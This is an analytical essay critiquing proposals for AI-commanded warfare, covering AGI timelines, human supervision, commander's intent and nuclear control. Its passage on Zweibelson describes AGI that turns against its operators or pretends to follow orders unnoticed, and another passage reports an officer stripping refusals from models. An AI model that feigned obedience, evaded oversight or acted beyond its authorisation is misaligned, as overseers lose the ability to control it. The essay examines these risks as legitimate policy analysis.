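AI agents command the swarms and answer to more senior agents. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 on the first of its ten targets, a tactical agent can reassign some of the remaining 9,000. A more senior agent might abandon the Taiwan Strait because it finds a better opportunity elsewhere. Lacey uses the term "battlefield singularity" for the point where these decisions are made faster than humans can think. Chinese officers were using the term soon after AlphaGo's victory.

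The statement of intent would probably run to tens of thousands of pages. Officers and AI would write it together, testing plans in thousands of simulations, and keep updating it in peacetime. Once the war began, the statement would be the commander's only order to the system. Lacey concludes that officers will need to understand war better than ever, because the decisive battles will be over before anyone can learn from them.

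The proposal leaves three tasks to people. They decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. They write the intent. And they fight on the ground after the opening battle if the loser refuses to give up or both sides run out of drones and missiles.

The first of these tasks is not fully secure, because Lacey also wants military systems to defend themselves without permission if an enemy attacks. The AI would therefore have to judge whether an attack had begun. Since it would also launch massive attacks within seconds, an AI that mistook a broken satellite for an enemy strike could start a war that no president had chosen.

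### When AGI might arrive

Lacey bases his date of 2035 on forecasts by the heads of AI companies. He cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for 2029 or 2030, Sam Altman of OpenAI for before 2030, and Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for 2026 or early 2027. The latest of these dates, the end of 2030, was a little over four years away when he wrote, and he doubles that time to allow for optimism.

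These executives know what their laboratories are working on, but they also have to attract investors, so doubling their most cautious estimate does not produce a latest possible date. General Westmoreland predicted an automated battlefield within ten years, and part of his forecast took 22 years to come true, more than twice as long as he expected.

Forecasters who don't run companies disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different things. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions. One is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass several tests of conversation, reasoning, mathematics and game-playing. The other is about a stronger system that must also pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges and direct a robot to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, sets a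 much higher standard for AGI, requiring it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey, August 2026 | AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task | By 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The stronger system, including the robot | October 2032 |
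| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (forecasters), if before 2100 |

The date in the last row assumes that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's median expert gave this an 80 percent chance, which, combined with the date, implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. However, the institute warns that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

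Lacey says the timelines in two essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, have proved remarkably accurate so far. But their most important predictions are for 2027. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI surpasses the best human programmers early that year and becomes superintelligent by the end of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, said in November 2025 that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he expected AGI around 2030. In April 2026 the project estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, which points to an early date for AGI if the trend continues.

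So 2035 is a reasonable guess, but not a limit. Lacey is also wrong that 2035 falls within the Pentagon's next five-year budget plan, which is due in early 2027 and covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The first plan to include 2035 is due in early 2030. His claim holds only for the dates given by the company heads.

He accepts that AGI might be decades away or never come, but says this would make little difference to military planners. He considers an AGI for warfighting, "or very close to it", inevitable because the American armed forces have recorded so many exercises, tests and simulations, and he says it may arrive "before Christmas". No armed force had publicly claimed to have one by late November, but the words "may" and "very close" make the forecast almost impossible to disprove. A program trained only for war would not be general, and it would learn the mistakes of the exercises and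 simulators that produced most of its records.

### Whether the faster side wins

Lacey gives no example of an army that lost because people were slower than machines. His main current evidence is the Iran war, in which he says AI-assisted planning made more than 13,000 strikes possible in 38 days. But American commanders say people approved those strikes, so the war is evidence that software can help people work faster without being removed.

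A fast opening attack has sometimes decided a war. In June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours, and Israel won within a week. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor disabled much of the American battle fleet in about two hours, but Japan lost the war because the United States could build ships much faster. Lacey himself calls war a matter of "mathematical attrition" and thinks both sides might run out of drones before either wins. In that case, the side with more drones in storage could win the war even if it lost the opening battle.

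The harm from pausing for a human decision depends on what the person is deciding. If 3,000 swarms each need a new target every ten minutes, officers must make 300 decisions a minute, so 300 officers could keep up if each decision took a minute. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs four minutes to reach a target ten kilometres away, so an extra minute would be a disadvantage, but not necessarily a decisive one. But the same officers could not steer millions of individual drones or stop a network attack that takes a tenth of a second.

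An army could therefore automate those tasks and still have people choose the swarms' targets. Lacey would reply that the enemy would gain a minute on every swarm and that 300 officers would struggle to coordinate. Researchers could measure the disadvantage by giving both sides in a simulation the same drones and delaying one side's decisions by a second, a minute or ten minutes, but Lacey cites no such test.

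Speed can also be a disadvantage. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an article from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that human commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace of a fight. AI built for speed can fall into a cycle of action and reaction. A commander who suspects that the enemy wants to draw out the drones early may do best to wait.

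Lacey has better grounds for doubting that people on the loop can supervise fast machines. An article for the Modern War Institute similarly argues that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, the commander is responsible for the result but never made the decision. It adds that a series of steps can cause serious harm even if each one looks harmless. A supervisor who can stop the machine only in theory still causes delay, without providing much of the benefit of human control. This is a reason not to rely on a stop button, but an army could respond either by removing the person or by limiting what the machine may do.

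### Orders for events nobody foresaw

A commander who spent two minutes on each page of a 30,000-page statement would need 1,000 hours to read it, or about six months of full-time work. By then, the staff and their AI would have changed much of it. The commander would probably approve a document that no one had read in full and that was partly drafted by the kind of AI it was supposed to control.

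This is very different from the commander's intent that armies use now, which can be short because a well-trained officer fills in what it leaves out. Lacey admits that his version is effectively a war plan. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) names the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke among the reformers behind command by intent. Moltke warned that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

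Lacey argues that AGI would need such long instructions, even if it could do every cognitive task as well as people, because it would pursue its orders without moral considerations unless officers wrote them in. This is coherent, because an AI could understand that an order to cut the power to a radar station was not meant to cut it to the hospital next door, and still not care. But rules for an agent that doesn't care about their purpose have to cover every case, while a decent officer needs to be told only the purpose.

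Suppose that forty minutes into the battle, enemy generals overthrow their president and broadcast an offer to stop fighting. If the intent requires the AI to accept any such offer, the enemy can fake one to gain time, but if the AI must ignore them all, it may go on destroying an army that has given up. An AGI might be better than any officer at judging whether the offer was real, but it could not know whether its own government wanted to make peace with the generals, because the government would not have decided yet. If the intent is the last order, the government cannot tell the AI its decision.

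Written instructions are more promising for narrower tasks. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, in which people set out beforehand what a weapon may do. Exercises and trials must first give people good reason to believe that the weapon can recognise lawful targets, and people must remain accountable for using it. An army could probably meet these conditions for a mine-hunting boat or a missile battery, but it could not hold a realistic trial of an entire war.

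### If the AI breaks down

Lacey concedes that AGI might be brittle and "collapse" when it meets something outside its training data. He uses this to argue that the United States still needs a well-trained conventional force. But the concession also weakens his main argument, because its second and third steps assume that the AI works. If the AI may fail in the opening battle, an army with people on the loop would not always lose.

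For example, suppose an unsupervised AI wins 80 percent of the battles in which it works and loses every battle in which it breaks down. Its opponent is slower but has people who can take over after a failure. Removing people is the better choice only if the AI breaks down in fewer than 37.5 percent of battles. An enemy would also look for ways to cause breakdowns, as the amateur who beat KataGo did. Lacey's claim that an army with people in or on the loop "will lose" therefore depends on an estimate of reliability that he does not provide.

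Brittleness also conflicts with his definition. People often have to deal with unfamiliar situations, so an AI that fails in them cannot do every cognitive task as well as people. His fallback, an AI trained specifically for war, would be more prone to this problem than a general one.

### Commanding agents as subordinates

Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, agrees that AI should act on a commander's intent when it is out of contact, but he would give it far less to do. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that officers should treat AI agents as subordinates instead of tools. Officers would assign the agents missions, certify them for specific tasks and bear the risk themselves.

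Nichols has practised this as a hobby since 2023. In his basement, six graphics cards and a stack of small computers run dozens of agents, which look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers do. When they fail, he loses his own money. He admits that this experience does not transfer directly to combat and that nobody checks his results. His hobby therefore shows that one officer finds the method useful, but not that it works better than treating agents as tools.

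His case for certifying agents by task is stronger. The research group METR measures how long a task takes a human expert and how often AI completes it. According to Nichols, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who knew only the average length of the tasks it could handle would trust it with the wrong tasks.

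Since nobody can punish an agent, Nichols concludes that the commander must carry the whole responsibility, even for tasks that agents write for each other. Unlike one soldier's bad day, a fault in a model can also affect a thousand agents at once. In Lacey's battle, thousands of agents could make the same mistake about a target.

The word "subordinate" fits less well when it comes to refusing orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but Nichols removes refusals from the models he uses, then tests the models again. He does this because their makers, for commercial or political reasons, trained them to decline some tasks. He wants the military to train its models on the law of war and officials to certify them. That might keep an agent within the law, but only if the tests include unlawful orders and the agent refuses them.

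He proposes a one-year trial with about half a dozen officers. Each would command a unit of AI agents and nine people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations, record every order and human intervention, and not use physical force. Unlike Lacey's plan, the trial could produce evidence of how well such units work before anyone had to depend on them.

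### Building intent into the software

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University agree with Lacey that a person who approves each strike at the end has too little control. By then, the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person chooses from what is left. Approving every earlier step would be too slow. Annett and Giordano therefore want to translate the commander's intent into limits and priorities that guide the software throughout (*Synthesized Command & Control*, Breaking Defense, May 2026).

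They borrow their model from signal processing. An audio equaliser separates sound into slow vibrations (bass) and fast ones (treble) and turns each up or down. In the same way, Annett and Giordano separate an AI system's behaviour into parts that change slowly, such as its mission, and parts that change quickly, such as its reaction to a new threat. If $A(f)$ is the strength of the behaviour at frequency $f$ and $W(f)$ is the weight that people have given it, the behaviour that results is

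$$S(f) = W(f)\,A(f)$$

Suppose a patrol boat has orders to guard a harbour, and a suspicious vessel appears that it could chase. The mission and the chase each have a strength of 10. Near the harbour, the commander might give both a weight of 1. Close to another country's waters, the commander could reduce the weight of the chase to 0.2. The chase's strength would then fall to 2, and the boat would stay with its mission.

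This scheme is attractive because people can make the boat more or less free to react without approving each turn. But many of the most important orders can't be expressed as frequencies. "Never fire on a hospital ship" should be an absolute limit, not a weight, and a single violation would hardly show in a spectrum. Annett and Giordano do allow for fixed constraints, but they report no working system or test. Someone must also choose the weights, which raises the same problem of foresight as Lacey's long order, though commanders could presumably adjust them during a battle.

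Their colleagues' versions of the model give people a larger role than the article suggests. INSS's *Losing the Loop* proposes the same model with mandatory human-in-the-loop checks and warns that risk grows when people become passive. If those checks cover the most important decisions, the model improves human approval more than it replaces it.

### A weapon that might choose its own aims

Lacey assumes in passing that superintelligent systems will remain "aligned", meaning that they will keep doing what their makers intend. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, regards the possibility that they won't as the central danger. He argues that AGI could turn against its operators, possibly without their noticing, whereas nuclear weapons, though terrible, cannot choose their own goals.

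The military theorist Ben Zweibelson defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant fields, which most writers would call superintelligence. His definition explains much of his disagreement with Lacey, because a machine that far surpassed its makers could pretend to follow its orders, rather than misread them as a machine only as good as a competent staff might.

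Lacey's plan for directing millions of drones might be irrelevant to a war fought with such a machine. Zweibelson describes "phantasmal war", in which AGI attacks a society's shared sense of what is real. In one of his scenarios, China's navy moves towards Taiwan, and almost overnight 80 percent of Taiwan's people stop wanting to resist. The only visible clue is that the remaining 20 percent seem to use computers and social media less.

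The scenario is fiction, and Zweibelson relies heavily on writers who already expect superintelligence soon. He also misreports a survey by Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, saying that one in three experts believed AI would harm or eliminate humanity. The experts estimated the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But his basic objection to Lacey, that writing better orders does not solve the problem if no one can verify that an AI will follow them, does not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

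Zweibelson also explains why armies might adopt such systems anyway. He quotes Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, who argue that once one side uses AI to speed up its decisions, the other will feel pressure to do the same. This could happen even if speed does not decide wars, as long as enough generals think it does. Zweibelson would respond by restricting China's access to chips and keeping the "Free World" ahead in the race to AGI. He acknowledges that fear of losing this race could also make democracies reckless.

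### Why people keep the nuclear decision

Even Lacey, who would let AI direct the entire opening battle, would leave the decision to start it to people. This limit makes sense largely regardless of how intelligent the machine is. A government that attacks first chooses the moment, so it gains almost nothing by deciding in a microsecond. The decision is also too rare for anyone to measure how well a machine makes it, and nobody can undo a war that began by mistake.

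These reasons are strongest for nuclear weapons. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked with the radar stations and satellites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. A machine that launched as soon as the warning appeared would have started a nuclear war, although a better one might have made the same checks faster.

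John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have only minutes to decide if they want to launch before enemy missiles land, but days or weeks in other situations. A country whose missile submarines would survive an attack can wait. Shanahan warns that if AI made submarines easy to find, countries would be less sure they could retaliate, and governments would have more reason to strike first. The Soviet Union took another approach with its Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, mentions the system as a precedent.

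Shanahan also argues that machines cannot replicate human reasoning, common sense or moral judgement. The claim about reasoning looks weaker as models improve, but the case for human control does not depend on it, because the consequences of an error and the question of who has authority remain the same.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." According to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), China's official summary made the same point. The statement is not binding and covers only the decision itself. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, without mentioning AI.

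The difference matters because an AI could mislead a president even if it has no part in ordering a launch. Suppose a program that tracks ordinary enemy trucks wrongly reports that missile launchers are leaving their bases. Analysts include this in a warning, and the president, who does not know that the report came from a program, orders a strike. A human still made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires. Shanahan thinks this indirect influence is harder to control than automated launch, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

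Two years later, both governments still endorse the principle but have done little to define it. After Donald Trump and Xi met in September 2026, China affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". The United States announced further talks by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures include no enforcement or verification. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which aimed to prevent accidents and misunderstandings without limiting what either side could build.

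Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent also gave a narrower version, that AI should not independently authorise major military operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

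Taken literally, the broader wording would rule out Lacey's opening battle and the automatic defences that navies already use against missiles. The narrower wording might allow both, since a president could authorise the war and leave every later decision to the AI. Before the September meeting, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had urged the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).
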